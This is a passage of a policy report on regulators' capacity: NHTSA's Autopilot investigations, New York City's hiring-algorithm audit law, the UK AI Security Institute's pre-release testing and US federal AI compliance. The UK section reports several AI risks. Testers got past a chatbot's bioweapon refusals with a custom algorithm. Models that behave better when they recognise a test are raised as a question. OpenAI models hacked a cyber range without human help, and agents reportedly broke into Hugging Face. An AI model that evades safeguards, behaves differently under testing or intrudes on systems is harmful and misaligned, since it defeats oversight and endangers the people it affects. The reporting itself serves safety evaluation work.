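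The number of investigations opened is a poor measure of the office's output, because manufacturers often agree to a recall before NHTSA opens a formal case. In 2019 the office received 75,267 complaints and oversaw 966 recalls, but opened only 88 investigations. Still, some of its delays had little to do with staff numbers. Managers took extra time to word rejections of petitions tactfully. When one manufacturer asked for more time to answer, the request led to a memo that staff finished four months after the answer was originally due.

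The inspectors also found that 41% of the office's records on potential defects lacked the scores it was supposed to use to set priorities. Some of the unscored records concerned fires and fuel leaks. Hiring more investigators might not have fixed this. NHTSA asked for 26 more posts in its 2023 budget and fully accepted ten of the inspectors' twelve recommendations.

### Tesla's Autopilot

Tesla's Autopilot can steer a car and control its speed, but the driver has to watch the road and be ready to take over. NHTSA therefore had to judge both how well the software drove and how well it kept drivers attentive.

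In June 2021 NHTSA ordered makers of driver-assistance and self-driving systems to report crashes in which the system had been on shortly before impact. Until then, NHTSA had learned of such crashes largely from complaints, police records and the press. Tesla has criticised the requirement, according to Fortune (2025). The order gave NHTSA better information, but companies are still hard to compare because a manufacturer whose cars transmit data automatically learns of more crashes, and so has more to report, than one that waits for customers to call.

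NHTSA opened an investigation into Tesla's Autopilot in August 2021, after cars using it had hit emergency vehicles parked at the roadside. The preliminary evaluation took about ten months and the engineering analysis nearly two years. NHTSA closed the case in April 2024, after about 32 months, twice the combined target for the two stages. By then it had linked Autopilot to hundreds of crashes, including at least 13 fatal ones, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Warns Trump Administration Gutting of NHTSA Puts Americans at Risk*.

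In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars without accepting NHTSA's analysis. The remedy was a software update that added more warnings for inattentive drivers. Owners did not have to visit a garage, so Tesla could apply the update much faster than it could have replaced a part. But in April 2024, NHTSA opened a second inquiry into whether the update had worked. Updated cars had continued to crash, and owners had to switch on part of the remedy themselves and could switch it off again.

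A mechanic can inspect a replacement pedal, but finding out whether a warning works requires data on how drivers behave. Suppose updated cars had ten relevant crashes a month before a recall and seven a month afterwards. A single month's drop could easily be chance. After a year, the totals would be 120 and 84, and a difference that large would occur by chance only about once in 80 comparisons if the update had no effect. Even then, NHTSA would need to know whether people had used the system as much as before, and the company holds that data.

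The same problem has recurred with driverless taxis. In November 2026, NHTSA was investigating whether a software fix by Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, had worked. Waymo's cars were still reported to be illegally passing stopped school buses, and the inquiry covered nearly 2,900 vehicles, according to International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026).

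### Staff cuts and new rules

NHTSA had begun to build its own expertise by then. It grew from about 600 employees to about 800 under President Joe Biden and set up a small team to oversee automated vehicles, according to Engadget's *Elon Musk's DOGE reportedly cuts staff at agency*. In February 2025, the Department of Government Efficiency, a cost-cutting group led by Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, cut about three of the team's seven members, Shakil reported for Reuters, citing the Washington Post. One of the dismissed engineers said that very few people in the federal government had understood the technology adequately, and that this understanding was now "almost nonexistent".

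Musk had an obvious conflict of interest, but the dismissed workers did not believe they had been targeted for examining driverless cars. Several were recent hires, whom the government could dismiss more easily. A regulator that recruits specialists for a new technology is especially vulnerable to such cuts, because the specialists are often its newest employees.

A spokesperson for NHTSA said the agency had laid off 4% of its staff in the first round of cuts and kept the positions critical to saving lives (Insurance Journal, *NHTSA Laid Off 4% of Staff, Spokesperson Says*, 2025). Far more people then left through voluntary departure programmes. Shepardson (2025) reported that NHTSA was shrinking from 772 employees in May 2025 to 555. Sean Duffy, the transportation secretary, said his department had cut no safety-critical employees. In January 2026 NHTSA reportedly had 554 employees, about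 30% below its 2024 peak of 790.

Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, told a hearing in 2026 that the automation office had just four people at one point. She also said NHTSA had opened 41% fewer recall investigations in 2025 than in 2024, and blamed the loss of resources. The cuts probably contributed, but a new administration may also have had different priorities, and the earlier growth in staff had not produced more investigations.

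The government kept the crash-reporting order but relaxed it in April 2025, giving companies five days instead of one to report serious crashes. Makers of driver-assistance systems also no longer had to report a crash merely because a vehicle needed towing. The changes reduce paperwork for companies and for NHTSA's smaller staff, but NHTSA hears about fewer of the minor crashes that might reveal a pattern before someone is hurt.

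The administration has also given NHTSA more work. In September 2026 Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy announced a national strategy for automated vehicles that includes the first federal standards for how competently they drive, according to the US Department of Transportation's *Trump's Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Unveils New National AV Strategy*. To write these standards, NHTSA will have to decide which situations a car must handle, how to test it and how many errors to allow.

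On the day of Duffy's announcement, Tesla began commercial service in Austin with its Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals. Tesla had certified that the car met all applicable safety standards. The same day, NHTSA opened an audit query into the data behind that certification and how far it depended on Tesla's view that some standards did not apply (NHTSA, *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026). If the query takes as long as the average one in the inspectors' 2018–2019 sample, it will still be open in July 2029.

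## New York City's audit law for hiring algorithms

New York City's Local Law 144 requires a yearly bias audit of some of the software that employers use to screen job applicants. Each employer decides for itself whether the law covers its software, much as Tesla decided that some safety standards did not apply to its Cybercab. Employers do not have to send their audits to the city.

The City Council passed the law in 2021, and the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) began enforcing it on 5 July 2023. No government had previously required bias audits of commercial algorithms. In December 2025 New York State's Comptroller, who checks how state and local bodies use public money, judged DCWP's enforcement "ineffective", as the law firm DLA Piper reported in *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

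### What the law requires

The law applies to an "automated employment decision tool", which is software that uses machine learning, statistics or similar methods to score, rank or classify people and substantially helps an employer decide whom to hire or promote. It covers screening at any stage, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023). It does not cover software that searches a collection of résumés for people to invite to apply, because they have not yet applied.

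Under DCWP's rules, a tool "substantially" assists or replaces an employer's judgment only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached some other way. Suppose two companies buy the same program, which scores applicants from 0 to 100. One needs an audit because it interviews the ten highest scorers, relying on the score alone. The other doesn't because it also gives recruiters the results of a writing test, which counts for more than the score.

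Before using a covered tool, an employer must have an independent auditor test it, and repeat the audit every year. The employer must publish a summary with the date of the audit, the source of the data and the results for each group. It must also notify candidates who live in the city ten business days before using the tool, and tell them which qualities it assesses. If the employer's website does not explain what data it collects for the tool, candidates can ask in writing, and New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) gives the employer 30 days to answer.

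The employer hires the auditor, as Facebook hired PwC. Auditors cannot be employees of the employer or the tool's vendor, or have a financial interest in either, but they do not need DCWP's approval.

Fines range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) puts the maximum at $547,500 a year, based on a single violation fined $1,500 every day. The law does not specify whether a violation means one tool, one applicant or one job advertisement, so the maximum could be much higher.

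### The impact ratio

The main figure in each audit is the impact ratio. A group's selection rate is the share of its applicants whom the tool advances, and its impact ratio is that rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. For tools that give scores, the auditor uses the share of each group that scored above the overall median in place of the selection rate (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, *Auditing the Audits*, 2025).

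Suppose a tool screens 400 men and 400 women, and advances 160 of the men (40%) and 136 of the women (34%). The women's impact ratio is 0.34 divided by 0.40, or 0.85, and the men's is 1. US federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination. This "four-fifths rule" is only a rule of thumb, but by that standard the tool looks acceptable.

Now suppose another 200 people applied without stating their sex, and the tool advanced 15 of the 100 women among them and 45 of the 100 men. Among all 1,000 applicants, it advanced 151 of 500 women (30.2%) and 205 of 500 men (41%), so the women's ratio falls to 0.74. The published summary would still show 0.85, with a note that the sex of 200 applicants was unknown. Gerchick's team found that missing data of this kind was a serious problem in the published audits, and that many tools could be breaking the four-fifths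 rule once the team accounted for it.

Other rules can hide poor results. Employers that use the same tool may pool their data, so the combined ratio can hide one employer's low ratio. Auditors may leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. In the audits that Wright's team collected, employers omitted a fifth of the ratios for this reason, mostly those for Indigenous groups. The audits do not have to consider age or disability.

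Local Law 144 does not require an employer to act on a bad audit result. A company could publish a ratio of 0.4 and keep using the tool. But other laws prohibit discrimination, and the published ratio could help a rejected applicant or a federal agency bring a case under them. An employer with a poor audit may therefore decide that risking a city fine for not publishing it is safer than publishing it.

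### Null compliance

Wright's team wanted to know how many employers were following the law. In October and November 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched the websites and job listings of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Of these, 14 reports and 12 notices came from the 267 employers with open jobs in New York City. Most of the employers in the sample had recently hired Cornell graduates, so the results may not apply to restaurants or warehouses.

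The study found no published audit for about 95% of the employers, but it could not show that they were breaking the law. An employer might not use a hiring algorithm, or might use one but believe that the law does not cover it. It might never have heard of the law, or be waiting for an auditor. It might also have withheld a completed audit, or posted it where the students did not look. The paper uses the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which outsiders cannot tell whether an employer that has published nothing is breaking the law.

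The researchers also emailed the employers, and 26 replied. Of these, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One company said it used automated tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for jobs in New York City. Another employer had published an audit with a long disclaimer saying the law did not cover its tool.

The published results were good, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. The tools may have been fair, but employers with good results also had more reason to publish them. Before the study began, one employer had taken down a report that showed ratios below 0.8 for two groups. The employer did not answer the researchers' questions, and may have removed the report because it had stopped using the tool in the city.

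Gerchick and five colleagues did a longer search, which took hundreds of hours, and by early November 2024 they had found 116 audits in 44 reports. Only about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, had published one. The city keeps no public collection of the audits, and some employers replaced the previous year's report with a new one at the same web address, so the researchers had to save their own copies to compare results from year to year.

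### What the auditors could see

For *Auditing Work*, Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 auditors and other experts in the second half of 2023 about how the audits worked in practice. Most of the people the study describes worked for private firms, and they complained mainly about vague definitions and vendors who would not share data, though Stein and colleagues cite the study as evidence of shortfalls in public bodies.

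The law places obligations on employers, but most employers lease their software from a vendor, which often holds the data. The city may have no jurisdiction over a vendor based elsewhere. One auditor described vendors as the "only adversarial" party and said the team had to be aggressive to get what it needed. Two others said non-disclosure agreements between employers and vendors had blocked their access. These private auditors had some of the same trouble as the public inspectors who examined Google's data and Toyota's code.

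Cen and Alur point out that even when auditors have access, the rules leave them to decide how to examine the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. One auditor told Groves's team that someone acting in bad faith could "very easily pick rows" of a client's data that would give excellent results. Another described a client that had no data on gender and assumed its applicants were half men and half women, because the US population is split that way. DCWP's rules forbid employers from guessing such information.

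The interviewees also disagreed about who counted as an independent auditor. Some thought an auditor should only test the tool, while others also advised the client on how to improve it. Some employers had reportedly let another of their own departments do the audit. Under DCWP's guidance, people who work for the employer are not independent, so a regulator that checked the auditors' names could have caught this.

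According to Wright's team, the auditors interviewed said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, would fail the four-fifths rule. Several had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. These are the impressions of a small group with a commercial interest in stricter enforcement, but they offer a plausible explanation for why so few published ratios were low.

The narrow definition of a covered tool was partly a result of lobbying. Groves's team read the 46 comments from DCWP's last round of consultation, in January 2023. Advocacy groups often asked DCWP to remove the "substantially assist" test because they expected employers to use it to exempt themselves. Industry groups asked DCWP to keep it, and it did. Some members of Groves's team had submitted comments themselves, so they were not neutral in this dispute, but the 23 employers' claims that they were exempt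 are consistent with what the advocacy groups expected.

The auditors did see some benefits. Several said the law had persuaded clients to keep better records of their AI systems and to discuss how they used them. One compared the law to the first pancake, which always turns out badly but makes the later ones better.

### The Comptroller's audit

The Comptroller's staff reviewed DCWP's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. They interviewed officials, read the department's procedures and made test complaints. Timko and Schmidt describe the method and findings in detail in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

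DCWP relied mainly on complaints to find violations, which suited the law poorly because rejected applicants rarely know that software played a part. DCWP's guidance asks people who complain to give the name and type of the tool, but an applicant who never received the required notice would probably know neither. Wright's team knew of no complaints when it published its study in June 2024.

People who tried to complain might not have reached DCWP. The Comptroller's staff called 311, the city's general helpline, and reported problems with hiring tools. The helpline misrouted 75% of these calls, so they never reached DCWP. It told one caller to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law. DCWP received very few complaints and had not investigated why, so the low number was weak evidence that employers were complying.

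DCWP had also reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The state's auditors reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 possible violations, involving the quality of the bias audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and how companies published the results. The 17 are problems rather than companies, and DCWP has not confirmed them. The 32 companies came from lists of companies with published audits, compiled by researchers at Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union. The comparison therefore shows how well DCWP reviewed published audits, but provides no information about employers that had published none.

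DCWP had written a formal "Enforcement Workbook" for these investigations and could consult the city's Office of Technology and Innovation for technical help. According to DLA Piper, the Comptroller found that the department neither used the workbook nor consulted the office when it judged possible violations, and blamed this for the inadequate reviews.

### What more staff could have fixed

Fixing some of these failures would have taken little money or expertise. The city could have given 311 operators a short script for complaints about hiring software. A reviewer with a checklist could have checked whether each published summary included the date, the source of the data and the number of applicants in each group. Judging the data and methods takes more skill, but DCWP could have asked the technology office for help before hiring its own specialists.

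The department told the Comptroller that it relied mostly on complaints because its resources were limited. This is plausible, since it also enforces many other laws. In January 2026 it had about 425 staff, including about 40 enforcement lawyers, 18 of whom worked on worker protection, according to Hearing Hearings, an unofficial online record of hearings. But it had also secured a $38.9 million settlement from Starbucks over the city's Fair Workweek law. The department could evidently take on a large employer when it made a case a priority, and it does not seem to have made enforcing Local Law 144 a priority.

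It is less clear what DCWP could have forced employers to reveal. Wright's team says that the law gives the department no power to investigate proactively or demand documents, while Timko and Schmidt report that the law allows proactive enforcement but DCWP rarely used it. DCWP could apparently have read employers' websites or written to them without waiting for a complaint, but compelling them to answer may be harder. The commissioner can issue subpoenas, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), but the firm discusses this power mainly in connection with consumer protection, so the power might not extend to every employer's hiring records.

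With those records, investigators could resolve some cases of null compliance by finding out whether an employer used a scoring tool and whether it had hidden an audit. They would still struggle to establish whether the tool "substantially" assisted the employer's decisions, because that depends on how recruiters used the score. Suppose a company interviews 50 of 1,000 applicants, and 48 of them are among the 50 highest scorers. The score probably decided who was interviewed, but a writing test that favoured the same people would produce the same pattern. Investigators would have to repeat this work for each employer, even where hundreds used identical software.

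Researchers and job seekers cannot do even this much, because they have no access to hiring records. Because of the law's wording, they cannot know the rate of violations, however many people DCWP employs. Wright's team proposes that the law cover any system that reduces applicants' data to a score or ranking, regardless of how the employer says it uses the result. An investigator could then tell whether the law applies by examining the software. The team also suggests collecting audits centrally in a standard format, which would show which employers had published them.

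Neither change would stop an employer from using a biased tool. DCWP could prevent this only if the law were amended to include a minimum impact ratio or a duty to correct poor results.

### The department's response and enforcement in 2026

DCWP told the Comptroller that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, but it was unlikely to have found any, because its complaint system was faulty and its reviews were weak. DCWP accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised clearer instructions for complaints, better training and record-keeping, and more use of the technology office. It agreed to monitor whether employers repeated their audits each year, and to interview employers and ask for demonstrations of their tools where appropriate.

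The department refused to study why it received so few complaints or to set up a process for finding violations without them. It also declined to investigate every possible violation the Comptroller had identified, though it said it might look at some. Better handling of complaints will help people who know that an employer has used a tool on them, but it will do little about employers that never tell anyone.

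Mayor Zohran Mamdani has since increased DCWP's budget and staff, and the department now has a Research and Analytics Division for complex investigations that rely on data. Its new commissioner, Samuel Levine, previously ran the Federal Trade Commission's consumer protection bureau. WilmerHale expects more aggressive enforcement and has advised companies to make a list of their automated hiring tools. In a speech shortly before a City Council hearing on AI in October 2026, Levine set out a strategy of enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026).

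It is too early to tell how much of this effort will go into hiring software, since Levine's early work has also covered pricing, subscriptions and other worker protections. In August 2026 the department's web page on the law, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, still listed the 2023 rule and guidance, so the new staff would have to apply the old "substantially assist" test. The New York City Council's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) requires a study of how algorithmic tools, including those for hiring and promotion, affect employees. If the researchers ask employers which tools they use and how, the city could get its first reliable estimate of how many audits it should expect.

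## The UK AI Security Institute and access to unreleased models

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) employs more than 100 technical specialists and tests frontier AI models, often before their release, but no law requires companies to give it models to test. New York's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, by contrast, had a law to enforce but did not use the technical help available to it.

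The institute began in 2023 as a government taskforce. That June, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak said the government was putting £100 million into it and that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had promised "early or priority access" to their models, according to DailyAI's *UK Secures Access to Models from OpenAI, DeepMind, and Anthropic* (2023). The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and was renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025. It is a research body inside government and has never been a regulator.

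### Money and staff

In its early days, the AI Security Institute reported just over 30 technical staff, some of whom had held senior posts at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or the University of Oxford. By mid-2026 it reported more than 100, about five times as many as Ireland's data protection regulator had in 2020.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that the institute recruited staff while paying less than private companies. Early access to models probably helps, because few jobs outside the AI companies let researchers study unreleased models. If so, losing that access might later lead staff to leave.

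A New York Times profile, reprinted in The Star as *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), describes four of the institute's experts trying to get a chatbot to explain how to make a biological weapon. The chatbot refused their direct requests, so they turned to a custom algorithm. An inspector without their skills might have recorded the refusal and ended the test there.

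The institute's future budget is less clear. In November 2026 the government said that its latest Budget had committed another £500 million to testing frontier AI, AI-powered cyber defences, and protection for schools, hospitals and councils, on top of £200 million from the last spending review (Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026)). Only part of this will pay for testing models. The institute may need much of the money, since MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) reports that it warned in July that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive".

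### The Bletchley promises

In November 2023 Sunak hosted an international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, where he announced a "landmark agreement" for governments and AI companies to test new models together before release. The companies included Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. No published text seems to have committed any of them to hand over a particular model by a particular date, which later made it hard to say whether a company had broken the agreement.

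Politico reported in April 2024 that most of the leading companies had not given the institute access to their models before release. According to the AI Safety Newsletter's summary, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not shared their models in advance, and only Google DeepMind, which is based in London, had. Anthropic had released Claude 3, then the most powerful publicly available language model, without giving the institute time to test it. Politico relied partly on unnamed sources, and companies disclose little about unreleased models, so its report may have missed some cases where companies shared models.

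The companies offered two explanations. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called testing before release "a nice idea but very difficult to implement". Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, objected to companies "jumping through hoops in each and every single different jurisdiction" and said Meta's main relationship was with the American institute.

Clark's difficulty is real. Suppose a company plans to release a model on the 30th. If the institute receives it on the 1st, testers can spend a week adapting their tests and two weeks running them, leaving the company a week to fix what they find. If the model arrives on the 25th, the results will probably come after the release. The company may also still be changing the model, so the results might not apply to the version the public gets. But a company that wanted outside testing could schedule time for it, as it does for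 its own testing.

Clegg's objection concerns duplication, and governments can reduce that by testing together. The British and American institutes soon did so.

### Better access, with exceptions

Anthropic gave the British institute access to Claude 3.5 Sonnet before releasing it in June 2024. Later that year the institute and its American counterpart jointly tested an upgraded version of that model and OpenAI's o1, also before release. Within months of the Politico article, two of the companies it had criticised were allowing the pre-release testing that Clark had called very difficult.

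By contrast, Google DeepMind, the only company to pass Politico's test in 2024, failed it at least once the following year. Google had signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a 2024 summit, promising to report publicly on its models' capabilities and risks. It released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without that information, and 60 British lawmakers accused it of breaking the commitments, as Nolan (2025) reported. Google DeepMind said it had shared the model with the institute, but confirmed that it had done so only after release. No public body could penalise the company for this.

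*AI giants are shying from safety pledges and pushing voluntary model testing* (Hersey, 2025) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic were building closer relationships with the testing bodies by September 2025. Cavanaugh and Camilleri, citing the government's accounts for 2025–26, say the institute has found dozens of vulnerabilities by testing frontier models before deployment. The companies and the institute both benefit, because a company that learns of a flaw at that stage can fix it before anyone exploits it.

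The companies also began to give the institute more access than ordinary users get. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests and add filters as a further safeguard. For some tests, they give the institute a version with these safeguards switched off, which shows what the model could do for someone who got past them. This is not white-box access, which would let testers see inside the model. Testers can measure a model's hacking ability from its actions alone, but they might need white-box access to answer other questions, such as whether the model behaves better when it recognises a test.

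### The White House request

Politico reported on 24 September 2026 that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the institute until American agencies had reviewed them. Two days earlier, Anthropic had launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna.

The Office of the National Cyber Director made the request to withhold models from the institute, according to Kelly's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026). A senior American official told Politico that "they're American companies" and that the government had the same policy for every new frontier model. The White House also wanted to secure American systems before partners received the models (Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026)). This concern is reasonable for models that can find security flaws,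 although it would also apply to releasing them to the public. Kelly also reports that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model to the institute.

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed the decision and that American developers could again give Britain early access (The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026)). Cavanaugh and Camilleri say the institute regained access after 17 days, but that is the time between the two newspaper reports, so the interruption may have been longer.

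The institute had the same staff and budget throughout. It could test a model after release like anyone else, but that would be too late for the company to fix problems before release.

### The test of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra

The institute measures models' hacking ability on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a range that imitated a small, weakly defended company. The institute then built harder ranges in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's cyber-defence agency. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls and no planted way in.

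On 1 December the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that the two OpenAI models had compromised the Zero Energy network in every completed run, without human help. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, and its quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

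The task was easier than attacking a real company because OpenAI's safeguards were off, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. Twelve successes in 12 attempts is also a small sample, since a model that succeeded 78% of the time would still succeed in all 12 about once in 20 such tests. Even so, the difference from GPT-5.6 Sol is too large for chance to explain. The National Cyber Security Centre said in response that organisations must reassess their resilience now (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*).

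The costs show why the institute worries about cheap tests. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run cost $168. If the testers had stopped each run at $100, at most half would have succeeded, and at a low enough limit none would have. A public body with a small computing budget could therefore report in good faith that a dangerous model was harmless.

The AI Security Institute said its results supported the "Critical" rating that OpenAI had given both models for cyber risk. Few of the regulators in the earlier cases could have checked a company's technical claim this thoroughly. But this case was easy in one respect, because OpenAI had already rated its models as dangerous. A company that called a model safe might be less willing to help the institute show otherwise.

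Finding a dangerous ability is also easier than showing that a model is safe. In November 2026, the institute wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, that current safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that no reliable evidence shows they will be adequate for much more capable systems (The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026)).

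### What the institute cannot do

Suppose the institute finds, three days before a release, that a few simple tricks defeat a model's safeguards, and the company thinks the finding is exaggerated. The institute can argue with the company and warn ministers, but it cannot order a delay or fine the company for going ahead. If the dispute turns bitter, the company can refuse to share its next model.

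MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee praised the institute's work in *Guardrails for growth* (2026), but warned that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access before release, disclosure of incidents, or action when government and company assessments differ. They listed ten gaps in the UK's rules, including the lack of legal powers to obtain models, verify companies' safety claims and stop a deployment.

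The institute's lack of power to stop a release matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. After a bad test result, a company can add safeguards to a model on its own servers, but it cannot recall copies already downloaded. The committee noted that Chinese developers are producing more open-weight models. The institute can test these thoroughly once they are released, but its warnings would then come too late to prevent the release.

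Companies also have no general legal duty to tell the institute when something goes wrong. In September 2026 Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, wrote to the AI minister to ask whether voluntary commitments were still enough after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face (House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026)). In the same letter she objected that Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, had taken a lobbying role at Anthropic while chairing ARIA, a public research agency. ARIA does not test models for the government, but a state that relies on companies' goodwill has more reason to worry about such ties.

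### Would legal powers cost the institute its access?

The government's main argument for voluntary testing is that a British law passed alone could restrict the UK's access to technology from abroad. Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, made this argument in a BBC interview in December 2026, when he rejected mandatory independent testing and said that frontier AI development is concentrated in the United States and China (Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026)). A company that disliked the law could release its model in Britain late or not at all.

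There is also a case for keeping testers separate from regulators. A company's engineers may speak more freely to researchers who help them fix a flaw than to officials who could fine them for it. The company may also offer things that are hard to specify in law, such as a version of the model without safeguards. The German accounting panel that examined Wirecard made the same argument about candour.

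That German system also suggests that legal powers and cooperation can coexist, since companies rarely refused to take part even though a public authority with stronger powers backed the panel. But Wirecard cooperated deceptively, so high participation does not prove that companies are honest.

Companies have reason to prefer voluntary testing, because it may persuade politicians that binding rules are unnecessary. They can also choose which models to submit and when. An institute that depends on companies' invitations has some motive to be lenient, as does a private auditor who hopes for repeat work. The AI Security Institute's published findings on GPT-6.2 Astra were not lenient, but outsiders cannot see what it decided not to test or publish.

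A British law might not have prevented the September interruption. OpenAI and Anthropic would have faced a legal duty in Britain and a request from the US government, and could have satisfied both by delaying their British release. But the law would have given them a reason to object to the US request, and the institute would have known that it had received any model on sale in Britain before release. No one knows how many companies would leave the British market rather than comply, because the UK has not tried such a law. The EU is a larger market, and its AI Office already has powers to demand access to models.

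In its 2024 election manifesto, the Labour Party promised binding rules for the developers of the most powerful AI models. In October 2026 its government was still struggling to agree on how far the rules should go, according to *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026). Ministers intend to pass the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which would require operators of essential services and data centres to report serious attacks within 24 hours, but the bill deals with their defences rather than testing AI models.

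On 30 November Burnham set out four principles for AI, including that independent experts should be able to check how developers manage risks. He told MPs that these experts might be "embedded within the AI labs", according to the transcript published in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). Liam Byrne, who chairs the committee that had listed the ten gaps, replied that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an outside evaluator's evidence. Embedded experts would see more, but they would still need the right to publish what they see.

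Burnham asked the companies to work with the institute but announced no law on access. He wants the G20 group of large economies to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI in 2027, when the UK holds the presidency. Reynolds's objection is to Britain acting alone, so an agreement that included the United States would weaken it. But the leaders' summit is not until November 2027, and Burnham told MPs that the world could not wait that long.

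## The US government's AI testing centre

The United States tests frontier AI through a small centre inside the Commerce Department. Like the British institute, the centre dates from November 2023 and depends on companies' consent. But it has much less money than the institute, has had three names in three years, and stopped publishing its findings in June 2026 on orders from Trump administration officials. Federal agencies already had a poor record of carrying out AI policy, and Stein and colleagues cite that record as evidence that public bodies fall short in auditing AI.

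### Forty-five instructions

*The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance* (Lawrence, Cui and Ho, 2023) checked whether the US government had carried out two executive orders and one law on AI. The orders, issued in 2019 and 2020, told agencies to promote AI research, plan how they would regulate AI and use it responsibly themselves. The law, the AI in Government Act of 2020, called for guidance and a new category of AI jobs.

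The researchers went through the three texts line by line and found 45 instructions, such as an order to publish a report by a certain date. In October and November 2022 they searched public sources for proof that officials had followed each one. They confirmed that officials had carried out 27% of the instructions and had missed the deadline for 16%. They could not tell whether officials had carried out the other 58%. The paper counts 11 instructions as carried out, though its other figures imply 12.

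Its abstract says more loosely that the researchers could verify "fewer than 40 percent", and later work such as *Between Niti and Nyaya* (2026) repeats that figure. Most of the remaining instructions were impossible to check from outside, so the figure does not mean that agencies ignored the other 60%.

Some of the missed deadlines concerned the shortage of skills. The government's personnel office missed its July 2022 deadlines for creating a job category for AI specialists and for estimating how many each agency needed.

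The 2019 order also required agencies with regulatory powers to publish a plan for AI. Each plan had to list the agency's legal authority over AI, the information it collected from companies and any rules it was considering. The plans were due in May 2021, but by November 2022 only five of the 41 agencies that the researchers examined had published one. The Department of Energy had written "None" in every section of its plan, while the health department had identified 11 relevant statutes. The agencies that had not published a plan included the Department of Transportation, which includes the road-safety regulator NHTSA, and the Commerce Department, which took on the testing of frontier AI a year later.

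Under the 2020 order, agencies had to publish a yearly inventory of their own uses of AI. The researchers counted the missing inventories in several ways:

| Agencies and sub-agencies | Number examined | No published inventory | Share missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| All that the order might cover | 220 | 168 | 76% |
| Those with more than 400 employees | 125 | 78 | 62% |
| Those already known to use AI | 49 | 23 | 47% |

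The last row is the fairest test, because an agency that uses no AI has nothing to list. The published inventories also had gaps. Customs and Border Protection had a public website about its face-recognition system for travellers, but its parent department's inventory omitted the system.

### Does missing paperwork mean missing capacity?

Writing a regulatory plan takes time and someone who understands both the agency's statutes and the technology. An agency that cannot list its own algorithms would probably also struggle to question a company about a more complicated one. Lawrence and colleagues cite an estimate that less than 2% of new machine-learning PhDs went into government in 2020, compared with 60% into industry. They conclude that agencies lacked expertise, staff and committed leaders. *One Bad NOFO?* (2025), a paper on AI in federal grants, interprets their analysis as a sign of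 poor training and limited resources.

The researchers did not measure any agency's staff or skills. They inferred a lack of capacity from the missing documents, which could have other causes. The inventory figures partly support this inference, since they imply that 90 of the 95 smaller agencies had published nothing, a far higher share than among large agencies. But smaller agencies are also less likely to use AI, and the orders left unclear whether agencies that used no AI had to declare it, the same "null compliance" problem as in New York.

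The orders also did not name the agencies that had to publish plans, and when the researchers asked a member of the responsible committee, they received no answer. Officials may have doubted that the rules would last, because President Donald Trump signed the second order in December 2020, weeks before leaving office.

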